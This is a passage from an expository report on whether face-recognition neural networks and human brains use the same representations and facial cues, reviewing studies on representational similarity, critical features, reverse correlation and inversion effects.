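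A third difficulty is that a state's effects depend on the rest of the system. Fodor and Lepore imagine a set of nerve cells whose activity makes an animal flee. The same cells, wired to one another in the same way inside a larger brain, might have a different effect or none. A simpler case is the pair of networks that are identical except for their thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95. Their geometries correlate perfectly, but the networks give different answers about Beth.

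Churchland replied in a 2001 essay, reprinted in *Neurophilosophy at Work*, that his measure compares abstract patterns of organisation, which electronic systems could share with brains, rather than whole brain states. He also rejected Fodor and Lepore's view of meaning, which he described as the view that a concept means whatever object or property it is causally connected to. Churchland held that a concept's meaning is the way it portrays the world, which depends on its place among other concepts.

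He illustrated this with satellite navigation. The same satellite signal could move a marker across a map of streets, mountains, sewers or missile sites. What each map portrays depends on its own structure, not on the signal. Similarly, the same set of photographs could drive one network that groups faces by identity and another that groups them by age, and the two networks would represent different things about the faces.

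Churchland also argued that the causal connections Fodor and Lepore rely on could not exist without a learned arrangement of this kind. No law of nature links light from socks, dolls or faces directly to a brain response, so a system has to learn how socks differ from shoes and mittens before it can respond to socks reliably. That seems right, but Fodor and Lepore could accept it. A learned arrangement might be necessary for responding to Anna without being what the response means, just as a telescope may be necessary for seeing a distant star without being part of what an astronomer means by "star".

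Another philosopher, Evan Tiffany, had noticed that Churchland's comparison seemed to rely on causes as well. To match a point in one network with a point in another, Laakso and Cottrell used their knowledge of which sample had produced each. Churchland answered with two imaginary face networks, each trained to sort photographs into four families. The typical faces of the four families form the corners of a solid in each network's space. If the solids have the same irregular shape, we can lay the longest edge of one along the longest edge of the other and rotate it until the corners meet. According to Churchland, corners that meet have the same meaning, and we can match them without knowing which families produced them. He allows one solid to be a mirror image of the other.

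This can go wrong with the three women. Suppose the distances in the first system are 1 between Anna and Beth, 2 between Beth and Carla, and 3 between Anna and Carla. In the second, they are 2, 1 and 3. Each system places the women on a line with Beth in between, but Beth is closer to Anna in the first and closer to Carla in the second. If we ignore the names, the best fit is perfect, but it pairs the first system's Anna with the second system's Carla. If we keep the names, the correlation between the two sets of distances is only 0.5.

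Three points on a line are easy to match incorrectly, and an accidental fit would be much less likely with thousands of faces. But if we want to know whether two systems both recognise Anna, we have no reason to discard the names, because we chose the photographs and know which ones show her.

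## Do brains and face networks arrange faces in the same way?

Since the late 2010s, neuroscientists have tested whether faces that produce similar responses in a face network also do so in the brain. The result depends on which brain area and network layer they compare. A network's middle layers usually match the brain's visual areas better than its last layers do. This is odd, because a face network uses its last layers to tell people apart.

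### Electrodes in the brain

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where the seizures start. *Convergent evolution of face spaces across human face-selective neuronal groups* (Grossman, Gaziv and colleagues, 2019) reports recordings from 61 such patients as they looked at pictures of faces, places and other things. Each picture appeared for a quarter or half a second, and the patients pressed a button whenever one came up twice in a row. Of 8,916 recording points, 96 responded more strongly to faces than to places or patterns, and these were in 33 of the patients.

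Each patient saw one or two of three sets of ten faces. For each of the 45 pairs of faces in a set, the team measured the distance between the brain's responses to the two faces, then did the same for the responses in every layer of the face network VGG-Face. Distances in the middle layers correlated with those in the brain, but distances in the earliest and top layers did not. The correlation was statistically significant for two of the sets. The third set, with only 23 recording points, showed a similar trend, but it was not significant after correction for the number of layers tested.

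The team then gave the network altered versions of one set of pictures, which showed famous people, and compared its new distances with the patients' responses to the originals. Removing the colour or the background made no significant difference. Pictures of the same people with another haircut or expression, or with their heads turned by about 45 degrees, weakened the match, and full profiles eliminated it. A classifier could identify the people across such changes 92% of the time from the network's top layer, but only about 65% from the layers that matched the brain. Grossman and colleagues concluded that these brain areas represent how a face looks in a picture more than whose face it is.

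That conclusion goes beyond the experiment, because the patients never saw the altered pictures. Their brains might have responded to a profile much as they did to the full face. Grossman and colleagues acknowledge this, and also point out that most of the faces were unfamiliar and that the patients did not have to recognise anybody, so a recognition task might shift the match towards higher layers.

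Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, recorded from the amygdala and hippocampus, areas deep in the temporal lobe that are involved in memory. Eight patients looked at 500 photographs of 50 celebrities while electrodes recorded 667 single cells. About 11% of the cells responded differently to different people. The team averaged the responses to each celebrity's ten photographs, so it measured distances between people rather than between pictures. Here the match with the network grew stronger through the layers and peaked at the output. The main analysis used only the ten celebrities to whom the cells responded most often, but the team found a similar pattern with all 50.

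Wang and colleagues also showed the photographs to a monkey and recorded from 53 sites in its inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a high-level visual area. The responses matched the network's intermediate to later layers, but the match weakened towards the output. Together, these findings suggest a simple account in which visual areas process a face's appearance and memory areas then process its identity, as successive layers do in the network.

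*Concurrent category-selective neural activity across the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* reports that face-selective responses along about 90 millimetres of the underside of the human brain all begin roughly 100 milliseconds after a face appears and largely overlap in time. In a network like VGG-Face, by contrast, each layer must finish before the next can begin. A brain region may therefore have the same geometry as a middle layer without being the middle step in a sequence.

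### Seven hundred moving faces

Ten faces are a small sample, and people seldom see faces as still pictures. *Modeling naturalistic face processing in humans with deep convolutional neural networks* (Jiahui, Feilong and colleagues, 2023) used 707 silent four-second video clips of unfamiliar people, mostly from interviews. These clips make 249,571 pairs. Twenty-one people watched the clips in a brain scanner. Another 39 arranged them on a computer screen, about 59 at a time, with similar-looking people close together. The team compared both sets of results with those from three face networks and two networks trained to recognise objects.

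The face networks' late-intermediate layers correlated most strongly with people's arrangements, at a level the team describes as close to the noise ceiling of 0.74. The correlation was much lower in the final layers. People arranged the faces mainly by gender, then by age and ethnicity, and the late-intermediate layers separated faces by the same categories.

To remove the effect of these categories, the team used groups of people who matched on all of them, such as 18 smiling white women in their twenties facing right. Another 100 participants rated the similarity of pairs of faces within these groups. Their ratings correlated only very weakly with the distances between the faces in the networks. The high score had therefore come mostly from sorting faces into broad kinds, which is of little use for telling apart people of the same kind.

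The match with the brain scans was much weaker. The noise ceiling in face-selective areas averaged about 0.4 and was above 0.7 in places, but no layer of any network reached a correlation of 0.1. The team estimated that the face networks accounted for at most 3% of the variation that a perfect model could have explained. Noise in the scans cannot fully explain the weak match, because the responses were consistent from person to person. In the face areas towards the back of the brain, over 80% of the time, one viewer's response to a clip was more like other viewers' responses to the same clip than to a different one.

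One likely reason is that the viewers saw people smile, talk and look around, whereas the team ran each of a clip's 120 frames through the network separately and averaged the results. The viewers may also have formed impressions of the people's characters, or noticed a resemblance to someone they knew. Jiahui and colleagues conclude that face networks are a good model of how people perceive general attributes such as age and gender, but a poor model of how they tell individuals apart or follow a moving face. The arrangement task supports the first part well. The claim about individuals is harder to establish from the scans, because the distances between brain responses reflect everything the viewers noticed, which may obscure some information about identity that the brain and the networks share.

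### Does a hard task leave few good solutions?

Brains and networks are very different, so any feature they come to share is probably important for recognising faces. Grossman and colleagues compare such a match to wings, which evolved separately in insects, birds and some mammals, and which engineers also built into aeroplanes. In 2021 the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins defended a general version of this argument. They reasoned that the harder a task is, the fewer good ways there are to do it, so systems that do a hard task well should come to resemble one another.

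All four rules for recognising Anna get every picture in the original album right. If we add pictures in which make-up covers her scar, only the eyebrow rule and the either-feature rule still work. If we also add pictures in which a hat covers her eyebrows, only the either-feature rule works. But we considered only four rules. A rule that also accepted the shape of Anna's ears might pass, and nobody knows how many rules could pass a task as hard as real face recognition.

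*An optimized solution for face recognition* (Michalowski, 2022) describes a network that Katharina Dobs trained in Nancy Kanwisher's laboratory at MIT to recognise more than 1,700 people and hundreds of kinds of object. Its training did not specify which images showed faces, yet its later stages developed units dedicated to them, much as the human brain has regions dedicated to faces. Dobs and Kanwisher think that any system trained to recognise both faces and objects would develop this specialisation.

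Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, studied pareidolia, the experience of seeing a face in an object such as a plug socket. They compared networks with people's behaviour and with magnetic recordings of brain activity, and found human-like pareidolia in networks trained to recognise both faces and objects.

These are similarities in overall organisation. Two systems could both separate faces from objects and still use different cues to tell Anna from Beth. If the difficulty of recognising individuals makes systems alike, we should expect two more specific results.

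A network's match with the brain does not depend on having learned to recognise individuals. Grossman and colleagues found that a network trained to classify objects matched the patients' brains about as well as VGG-Face, which has the same design but was trained on faces. Some training did matter, since the match nearly disappeared when they gave VGG-Face random settings. Jiahui and colleagues also found that object networks matched the scans about as well as face networks, although the object networks were much worse at matching the arrangements people made. Grossman and colleagues suggest that the match with the brain may come from features that are useful for objects in general.

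The other is that systems should be most alike in the layers that identify people. The three face networks in the study of moving faces were least alike in those layers. Their middle layers correlated with one another above 0.7, but the correlations between their final layers were 0.35, 0.46 and 0.66. Jiahui and colleagues suggest that the final layers may be biased towards the photographs in each network's training set. The visual areas of the brain also matched the final layers poorly. The cells that Wang and colleagues recorded in the amygdala and hippocampus are an exception, but they came from only eight patients.

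Research on objects offers the convergence argument some support. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* compares nine networks with 8 to 201 layers and reports that, after training and fitting, all of them predict the geometry of human IT cortex well. The networks may have converged on similar representations, or flexible fitting may have hidden differences between them, as Avitan and Golan's simulations suggest it can.

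A defender of the argument can reply that people and face networks have different tasks. A face network only has to identify people, while a person also has to follow other people's expressions, notice where they are looking and guess what they want. We should then expect the two to be alike only where their tasks overlap. This reply is reasonable, but if we accept it, equal accuracy at identifying faces gives us less reason to expect a similar geometry.

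### Different cues, same distances

Different cues can produce identical distances, as they did with the eyebrow rule and the scar rule. The same can happen with features that vary by degrees. Suppose that four women differ in the distance between their eyes and in how light their hair is, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Woman | Eye spacing (mm) | Natural hair | Hair after dyeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60 | 1 | 4 |
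| Beth | 61 | 2 | 1 |
| Carla | 63 | 4 | 5 |
| Dora | 64 | 5 | 2 |

One system represents each woman only by her eye spacing, and another only by the lightness of her hair. With natural hair, Anna is 1 away from Beth, 3 from Carla and 4 from Dora in both systems. The distances between Beth, Carla and Dora also match, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1, even though the systems use different features.

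Now suppose the women dye their hair. The distances in the eye system stay the same, but in the hair system Anna is now 3 away from Beth, 1 from Carla and 2 from Dora. Over all six pairs, the correlation drops to −0.64, even though neither system has changed.

Features of real faces vary together too, though less neatly. Men and women differ on average in hair length, jaw shape and eyebrow thickness. A system that relied on hair and one that relied on jaws would both put most men in one region and most women in another, which could be enough to produce a high correlation on a mixed set of faces. This could partly explain the match between people's arrangements and the late-intermediate layers.

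A prominent feature can also mask a subtle one. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) cites work by Lampinen and colleagues on how networks can represent simple features more strongly than complex ones, which biases similarity scores. If hair colour accounts for most of the distance between faces in a network, a faint cue that the network needs to tell two blonde women apart will barely affect the score.

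In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) tested how badly such comparisons can mislead. They trained one network in the normal way to sort small photographs into ten categories, such as dogs and ships. They trained others of the same design on copies of the photographs with a single pixel added, whose position indicated the category. These networks learned to rely on the pixel. They sorted marked photographs perfectly but did no better than guessing on unmarked ones.

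In one version, the team positioned the pixels so that categories with similar responses in the normal network had pixels close together. On marked photographs, the pixel network's distances correlated with the normal network's almost as strongly as two normal networks' distances correlated with each other. When the team put the pixels in unrelated positions, the correlation was much lower.

The same method worked with recordings from the IT cortex of macaque monkeys. This time the team added a small patch to each image and chose its positions to mirror the geometry of the monkeys' responses. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys' geometry as well as a normally trained network did, even though the monkeys had seen the images without the patch.

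In their last simulation, Dujmović and colleagues positioned the pixels using only a common-sense hierarchy of categories, rather than data from the monkeys' brains. They put the pixels for living things close together and away from those for inanimate objects, with the pixels for human and animal faces nearer to each other than to those for bodies. A network that relied on these pixels matched human IT cortex as well as a normal network did. The match was significantly worse when the pixels were positioned at random.

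Many real features could have the same effect, because animals tend to be more like other animals than like aeroplanes in colour and texture as well as in shape. Misleading scores are therefore plausible in practice, but Dujmović and colleagues do not claim to have shown that any published match is false. Showing that would require finding the feature responsible.

A follower of Churchland could deny that the scores are misleading. If what a state represents depends on its place among other states, two systems with the same geometry represent the same things, whatever cues they use. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the geometry can match on one set of images and not on another. In the example of the four women, the two systems would have had the same representations before the women dyed their hair and different ones afterwards. Churchland's follower could say that the geometry has to match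 for all possible faces, in which case the systems represented faces differently all along. But then no experiment with a limited set of faces could establish that two systems represent faces in the same way.

### Predicting a brain and sharing its geometry

Researchers can also measure how well a network's responses predict a brain's. They usually do this with weighted sums, as Thobani and colleagues did to predict one brain from another. In The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Alex Williams warns against confusing such predictions with geometric similarity. One system can predict another well even if the second predicts the first poorly, whereas a geometric score is the same in both directions. Williams says that good prediction means one system carries the information needed to reconstruct the other, while a high geometric score means both organise that information in the same way.

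The four women illustrate this too. Suppose a brain region represents only eye spacing, while a network has one unit for eye spacing and another for hair. After the women dye their hair, the network's units still predict the brain region's responses perfectly, with a weight of 1 on the eye unit and 0 on the hair unit. The brain region's responses cannot predict the hair unit at all, because eye spacing and dyed hair are uncorrelated among these women. The correlation between the two sets of distances is 0.43. A researcher could therefore report a perfect match, a partial failure or a modest match for the same pair of systems, depending on the measure.

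A network can also predict brain activity well using the wrong features. Brain-Score, a public ranking, ranks networks partly by how well they predict recordings from monkey IT cortex. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) used such recordings in a controlled experiment to test which visual features drove the predictions. They concluded that good predictions are not a good measure of how similar the network and the brain are.

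Williams mentions a review that counted well over 30 measures of similarity, and recommends reporting several of them. Some need care even when used only to describe geometry. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the uncorrected form of CKA, a popular measure, can reach its maximum on random data. One reason is that it counts each image's similarity to itself. If a system has many more units than there are images, its random responses to different images are all about equally unlike one another, but each is identical to itself, so any two such systems appear to agree. A corrected version of CKA removes this error. Correlating only the distances between different faces, as in the example of the four women, also avoids it, but cannot show which cues produced the distances.

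### From matching scores to interventions

Some philosophers argue that even a carefully calculated score cannot establish a shared mechanism. To explain how the brain recognises objects, a network would need parts that correspond to parts of the brain's mechanism and affect one another in the same way. Cao and Yamins think existing networks are already similar enough to the brain to meet this requirement. Bojana Grujičić disagrees in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, arguing that researchers must choose how to measure distance, that different choices identify different mechanisms, and that the method provides no way to determine which mechanism matters for recognition.

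Suppose that three brain cells fire at rates of 1, 2 and 3 for Anna, 2, 4 and 6 for Beth, and 1, 3 and 2 for Carla. The straight-line distance from Anna is 3.7 to Beth and 1.4 to Carla. But if we measure distance as 1 minus the correlation between the firing rates, it is 0 to Beth and 0.5 to Carla, because Beth's response has the same pattern as Anna's at twice the strength. In the brain, whether Anna is closer to Beth or Carla depends on whether later stages respond to the strength of the firing or only to its pattern. Grossman and colleagues used straight-line distance for their recordings and Jiahui and colleagues used correlation for theirs, so the two teams measured slightly different geometries.

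The choice would matter less if researchers knew how later stages of the brain use these responses. They can learn more by changing something in one system and checking whether the other behaves as predicted. In *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, Grujičić and Illari discuss two studies that did this with networks trained on objects.

In the first, published in 2019, Bashivan and colleagues fitted a network to recordings from V4, a visual area in the brains of macaques. They then used the network to design images that should activate a chosen site in V4 more strongly than any natural picture had, or activate one site while keeping its neighbours quiet. The researchers were able to control the cells' activity by showing the monkeys these images.

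This is a harder test than matching a fixed set of pictures, because the new images can separate features that usually occur together. The network that relied on an added patch would probably fail. An image designed to activate that network strongly might contain little more than a patch in the right place, and we have no reason to expect a monkey's cells to respond strongly to it.

In 2022, Sexton and Love instead replaced the activity in a layer of a network with data from a brain and tested whether the network could still recognise objects. If it can, the brain activity must contain information that the network's later layers can use, but the brain itself may not use it. The three-state machine, for example, had information about whether Anna had appeared an even number of times but never used it.

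Grujičić and Illari conclude that these interventions have improved prediction and control but have not yet explained how the brain recognises objects. The evidence still supports conflicting accounts of which parts of the brain do what. A network that lets us control a brain cell models something about what makes the cell respond, but may not model what the cell contributes to recognition.

For faces, an intervention can be as simple as changing the picture. Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, call for more studies that alter images in ways suggested by theory and then compare the geometries. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) asks whether brains and networks preserve the same transformations, as well as the same relations between objects. For faces, this would mean checking whether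 turning Anna's head or dyeing her hair shifts her position among the other women in the same way in the brain and the network. Grossman and colleagues gave VGG-Face pictures of turned heads, but the experiment would also require showing those pictures to the patients.

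## Do people and face networks rely on the same facial features?

The second of Schyns, Snoek and Daube's three degrees of equivalence requires people and a face network to share cues. An experimenter can test this by editing a feature, such as Anna's eyebrows, and seeing whether both the people and the network change their answers. The experimenter can also vary many features at random.

### Editing faces and varying them at random

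Editing only tests features that somebody has thought of, and it can mislead if one edit is bigger than another. Doubling the thickness of Anna's eyebrows changes more of the picture than moving her mouth down by a millimetre, so a stronger response to the eyebrows may only reflect the size of the edit. Researchers can check for this by comparing the original and edited pictures pixel by pixel.

In *reverse correlation*, the experimenter generates many faces that vary at random, records viewers' answers and identifies which variations went with each answer. This removes the need for a list of suspected features. *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework* gives the example of a familiar colleague called Mary, a white Western woman of 36. A computer starts with the average face of such women and adds random variation. The resulting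 faces share Mary's age, sex and ethnicity, and the viewer judges from memory how much they look like her.

Suppose that a viewer rates four random faces for their likeness to Anna, on a scale from 1 to 6:

| Eyebrows | Nose | Likeness to Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Thick | Wide | 5 |
| Thick | Narrow | 5 |
| Thin | Wide | 2 |
| Thin | Narrow | 1 |

The average rating is 5 for thick eyebrows and 1.5 for thin ones, a difference of 3.5. The averages for wide and narrow noses are 3.5 and 3, a difference of 0.5. This viewer therefore relies much more on the eyebrows than on the nose. The experimenter can also add the influential variations to the average face to produce a picture of how the viewer remembers Anna. Real experiments vary many more features at once and need far more trials.

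Random variation also separates features that occur together in ordinary photographs, as Anna's eyebrows and scar did in the album. But averaging each feature's effect can miss a cue that works only in combination with another. If a viewer answers "Anna" whenever the eyebrows match the hair in colour, dark eyebrows will lead to that answer as often as light ones. The average effect of eyebrow colour is then zero, although changing it would reverse every answer.

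### Critical and non-critical features

In *Face recognition depends on specialized mechanisms tuned to view-invariant facial features*, Abudarham, Grosbard and Yovel (2021) tested networks with face edits they already knew mattered to people. In earlier experiments, participants had compared pairs of faces on 20 features, such as which face had thicker lips. The two faces were seen from either the same angle or different ones. People were good at comparing hair, lip thickness, eye colour, eye shape and eyebrow thickness, but poor at comparing the distance between the eyes, face proportions, mouth size and nose shape.

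The researchers then edited the faces. After they replaced four or five features from the first group, participants no longer recognised any of the celebrities in the test. Replacing five features from the second group left George Clooney recognisable. They therefore called the first group *critical* and the second *non-critical*.

For the comparison with networks, the team used 25 people and paired a reference photograph of each with four others:

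- another photograph of the same person;
- that second photograph with non-critical features replaced;
- that second photograph with critical features replaced;
- a photograph of somebody else.

People rated the pairs with critical changes as no more alike than photographs of two different people. Non-critical changes also lowered the similarity ratings, but by less. Both kinds of edit changed the raw pixels of the reference photograph by about the same amount, so the size of the edits cannot explain the difference in ratings.

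Abudarham and her colleagues trained two versions of their main network, both with the same design. One learned from 300,000 photographs of 1,000 people, and the other learned to sort pictures into 1,000 object categories. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, where people score about 97.5%, the face-trained version scored 96.5% and the object-trained version 69.8%. In the last layer before the output, changing critical features moved the face-trained network's representation of a face further than changing non-critical ones did. This gap was significantly smaller in the object-trained network. A second design gave similar results.

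The preference for critical features emerged only in the later layers of the face-trained network. Retraining just the last two stages of the object network on faces raised its accuracy to 95.7% and made its responses nearly identical to those of the fully face-trained network. Across 17 layers, sensitivity to critical features correlated with accuracy at 0.98. This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because successive layers of one network are not independent and anything that grows steadily from layer to layer would correlate with accuracy.

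Abudarham and colleagues think that a network comes to prefer critical features, without being instructed to, because they look much the same when a head turns. Their face-trained network represented two photographs of one person from different angles as more similar than front-facing photographs of two different people. Their object-trained network showed the opposite pattern.

Rosemblaum, Guy and colleagues (2025), in *Concurrent emergence of view invariance, sensitivity to critical features*, tested this explanation by training a network on 64 combinations of between two and 1,000 people and between one and 300 photographs of each. Accuracy on face matching stayed at or below 75% with fewer than ten people or fewer than five photographs per person, however large the other number was. Sensitivity to critical features and tolerance of turned heads developed together with accuracy, and all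 three needed both many people and many photographs of each. The need for many photographs makes sense if a network with one photograph per person can tell the photographs apart by their lighting or background, and only learns what stays the same about a person from seeing them repeatedly.

These results are good evidence that people and face-trained networks use some of the same cues, but they don't show which ones, because each edit replaced several features at once. The team also measured distances between embeddings rather than the network's answers, and whether a larger distance changes an answer depends on the threshold. The face-trained network's pattern of distances still differed significantly from people's ratings, though by much less than the object-trained network's did.

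Abudarham and colleagues claim only that a network relies on information that correlates with the critical features, not that it measures the thickness of lips. For example, thicker eyebrows also increase the contrast around the eyes, so a network that responded to the contrast would pass the same test. Researchers would need further edits, such as lighter eyebrows of the same thickness, to distinguish a response to thickness from a response to contrast.

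### Does the spacing of the features matter?

The distance between the eyes was on the non-critical list, but psychologists have long thought that people use the spacing of the features to tell similar faces apart. Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, tested how strongly face networks respond to this spacing. They edited photographs of 48 women. Some edits changed the spacing by moving the eyes closer together or further apart, or the mouth up or down. Others changed the features by swapping in another woman's eyes or mouth.

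The team then compared opposite versions of each woman's face, such as one with close-set eyes and one with wide-set eyes. In both face networks they tested, changing the spacing altered the embeddings more than swapping features did. The spacing edits also changed the raw pixels somewhat more, but that can't fully explain the result, because the networks enlarged the spacing differences and left the feature differences about as large as they were in the pixels.

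This seems to conflict with the earlier work. If people hardly respond to the distance between the eyes but networks respond strongly to it, the two rely on different cues. However, Strehle and colleagues tested no people, and they swapped one feature at a time, whereas Abudarham's team replaced several. Strehle's team also adjusted the spacing until they could just see the change, without a fixed limit on its size, and the donated eyes might happen to resemble the ones they replaced.

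It is also unclear which features people use. They may use a distance they are bad at judging, just as Polanyi's subjects responded to syllables they could not name. The finding that people still recognised faces after non-critical edits is harder to dismiss, but small differences in spacing might matter more for telling apart two similar women than for recognising George Clooney. Strehle and colleagues call for a direct comparison in which people and networks judge the same edited faces.

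A related conference presentation, *Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like shape bias in face similarity judgments* (Strehle and Tong, 2025), describes the evidence about networks' sensitivity to face shape as mixed. It reports that a face-trained network favours shape, as people do, when judging how similar faces are.

### Four colleagues and five networks

Daube and colleagues used reverse correlation and gave people and networks the same faces. They generated the faces with a computer model that controls a head's three-dimensional shape separately from its *texture*, the colouring of its surface. All fourteen participants knew the same four colleagues. On each of 1,800 trials, a participant saw six random faces, picked the one most like a particular colleague and rated the likeness on a six-point scale. Participants had no photograph of the colleague, so they had to rely on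 memory.

The team trained five networks on about three million images from the same computer model. All five had the same basic design for turning an image into an embedding, but their training goals differed:

| Network | What it learned to do |
|---|---|
| Triplet | Place images of one person close together and images of different people far apart, as FaceNet does |
| Identity classifier | Say which of 2,004 people an image shows, including the four colleagues |
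| Multiple classifier | Do the same and also report six other properties, such as age and lighting |
| Autoencoder | Compress an image into an embedding and rebuild the image from it |
| View-invariant autoencoder | Compress an image taken from any angle and rebuild the face as seen from the front |

The team predicted each participant's ratings from weighted sums of the numbers in each network's embedding. It chose the weights using some of the trials and tested the predictions on others. It also predicted the ratings from the shape and texture measurements used to generate the faces. Shape predicted the ratings, but texture did not.

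#### Testing for the same information on the same trials

A network's embedding and the shape measurements might predict a person's ratings equally well but for different reasons. To check, Daube and colleagues measured how much of the information about the ratings was common to both.

*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. Suppose that a viewer's ratings are simply "high" or "low", and each is equally likely. A prediction that makes the rating certain supplies one bit, and a prediction that leaves it at 50–50 supplies none. Over four typical trials, three sources might supply the following information:

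| Trial | Face shape | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two networks predict the viewer's ratings equally well on average, but on different trials. Network A predicts the ratings on the trials where face shape also predicts them, while Network B predicts them on the others. The *redundancy* between two sources is the information about the ratings that both provide. It is 0.5 bits for face shape and Network A and zero for face shape and Network B, so Network B must be using something else, perhaps skin colour.

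In the experiment, the view-invariant autoencoder predicted people's ratings best, followed closely by the ordinary autoencoder. Both did about as well as the shape measurements, and the three other networks did less well. The better a model predicted the ratings, the more its information overlapped with the shape measurements. Adding the shape measurements to either autoencoder's embedding did not improve the predictions, so the embeddings already contained the shape information that mattered for predicting the ratings.

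Neither autoencoder is a face network by this report's definition, since neither learned to tell whose face is in an image. Daube and colleagues suggest that networks trained only to identify people can succeed by relying on a few isolated features, which is compatible with Abudarham's results. Learning to identify people may lead a network to use more of the cues people use than learning to identify objects does, but fewer than learning to rebuild a whole face.

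The finding about texture is harder to reconcile with Abudarham's list, which includes eye colour. One possible explanation is that the random faces differed a lot in shape but only slightly in colouring. Reverse correlation can only detect the influence of a feature that varies enough, so in that case it would probably have missed a viewer's reliance on eye colour.

#### A simple summary of the pixels

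The team also tried *principal component analysis*, a much simpler model that doesn't use a neural network. It finds the main patterns of pixel variation across a set of images, then describes each image with numbers that measure how much of each pattern it contains. With 512 of these numbers per image, it predicted people's ratings almost as well as the autoencoders did. Its information also overlapped with face shape, and the results at this stage of the study gave no strong reason to prefer the best network over it.

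Reverse correlation showed some differences between the models. The team reconstructed the faces of the four colleagues from each model's predicted ratings, as it had from the participants' real ratings. On average, the view-invariant autoencoder's reconstructions were closest to the participants', and all five networks' reconstructions were closer than the pixel summary's.

The models differed most clearly on new kinds of picture. The team exaggerated the features that had mattered for recognising each colleague, then turned the heads 30 degrees to either side, aged the faces to 80 or changed their sex. Twelve new participants said which colleague each picture resembled. The view-invariant autoencoder matched their accuracy best overall. The pixel summary did badly when the heads were turned, but did slightly better than the view-invariant autoencoder on the aged faces. It had presumably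 worked on faces in a single pose because the same part of the face always fell on roughly the same pixels, which is no longer true once the head turns.

The comparison with people still has a weakness, because the team fitted the weights to each participant. The experiment shows that an embedding contains the shape information a participant uses, but the network might not use that information in the same way to identify somebody. The team failed to predict the ratings without fitting. Avitan and Golan's simulations are a reason for caution about fitted weights, though random faces and new poses make a false match less likely here.

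Some fitting may be unavoidable because the participants disagreed with one another. The models predicted a participant's ratings better than other participants' ratings did. Two people who work with the same colleague may therefore remember her face differently, in which case a network cannot match both exactly.

### Upside-down faces and faces of other races

People find it disproportionately hard to recognise upside-down faces (the *face inversion effect*). They are also less accurate with faces from races they have seen less often (the *other-race effect*). For decades, researchers took such patterns, called *behavioural signatures*, as evidence that the brain processes faces in a special way.

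In *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found both effects in networks trained to recognise faces. Networks trained on objects showed neither effect, even when they were also trained to detect faces and saw as many faces as the face-recognition networks did. The effects therefore seem to come from learning to tell people apart, not merely from seeing many faces.

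But a signature is weak evidence of which cues a system uses. Suppose one network recognised Anna only by her eyebrows and another only by her scar. If both had learned from upright photographs, both would probably do worse on upside-down photographs of her. An inversion effect, like a match on an easy test, therefore hardly changes the odds that a network's cues are human-like.

An inversion effect can occur with cues that have nothing to do with faces. Dobs and colleagues trained a network to tell cars apart, and it did worse on upside-down cars than on upright ones. When they trained networks on upside-down faces, the effect reversed. The inversion effect therefore depends on the orientation of the training images.

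These signatures are still weak evidence of similar cues. Object-trained networks lacked them, so a network that has them probably resembles people in its task and experience, which makes it slightly more likely to have learned similar cues. Several signatures together would be stronger evidence than one, provided they do not all result from the same training. To identify a shared cue, though, an experimenter has to change a property of the face and find that people and the network respond alike.

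### Faces in objects

Gupta and Dobs used both kinds of evidence in their study of faces in objects, and the two gave different results. They compared five networks of the same design with magnetic recordings of brain activity from 22 people who had viewed 32 real faces, 32 objects that looked like faces and 32 matching objects that did not. The network trained both to identify people and to categorise objects had a correlation of 0.13 with the recordings. A network trained only to categorise objects had a similar correlation of 0.14.

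The team then hid parts of each picture to find out which regions had led a network to answer "face". On a scale from 0 to 1, the "eyes" of the objects scored 0.72 for the network with both kinds of training. They scored 0.42 for the object network, lower than the 0.56 they scored when it answered "object". That network relied on the "mouth" instead. Earlier research had found that people rely most on the eyes when they see a face in an object. Only the network with both kinds of training shared this cue, although that network had no advantage in matching the recordings.

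Even this network differed from the brain. In the brain recordings, responses to face-like objects were most similar to responses to real faces at 165 milliseconds, and to responses to ordinary objects at 255 milliseconds. In the network, the two peaks were in neighbouring layers. Gupta and Dobs suggest that later brain areas may send signals back to earlier ones, which a network that processes an image in a single forward pass cannot do.

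### Vision transformers and multimodal models

Most of the networks in these experiments are *convolutional*, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image. Many newer systems are *vision transformers*, which divide an image into patches and calculate how much each patch should draw on the others. *Multimodal models* take in text as well as images, and many can answer questions about a photograph.

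*SCOUT* (August 2026) describes a method for finding nameable properties in the embeddings of four face networks, two of which are transformers. The method edits the embedding directly and uses separate programs to picture the result, but it does not put those pictures back through the face network. This can show what information an embedding contains. However, nobody can edit a person's memory of a face in the same way, so researchers would still have to edit photographs to compare the networks' cues with people's.

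There has been little point in asking which cues multimodal models use to identify people if they can hardly do the task. In *Face-Human-Bench* (2025), several small open models scored between 44% and 57% on face recognition, where guessing would score 50%. *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) tested 28 models, including GPT-4o, on 5,000 questions about faces and found significant room for improvement. Both papers date from January 2025. Nine months later, *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (2025) was, as far as its authors knew, the first to test such models on the standard face recognition datasets under comparable conditions.

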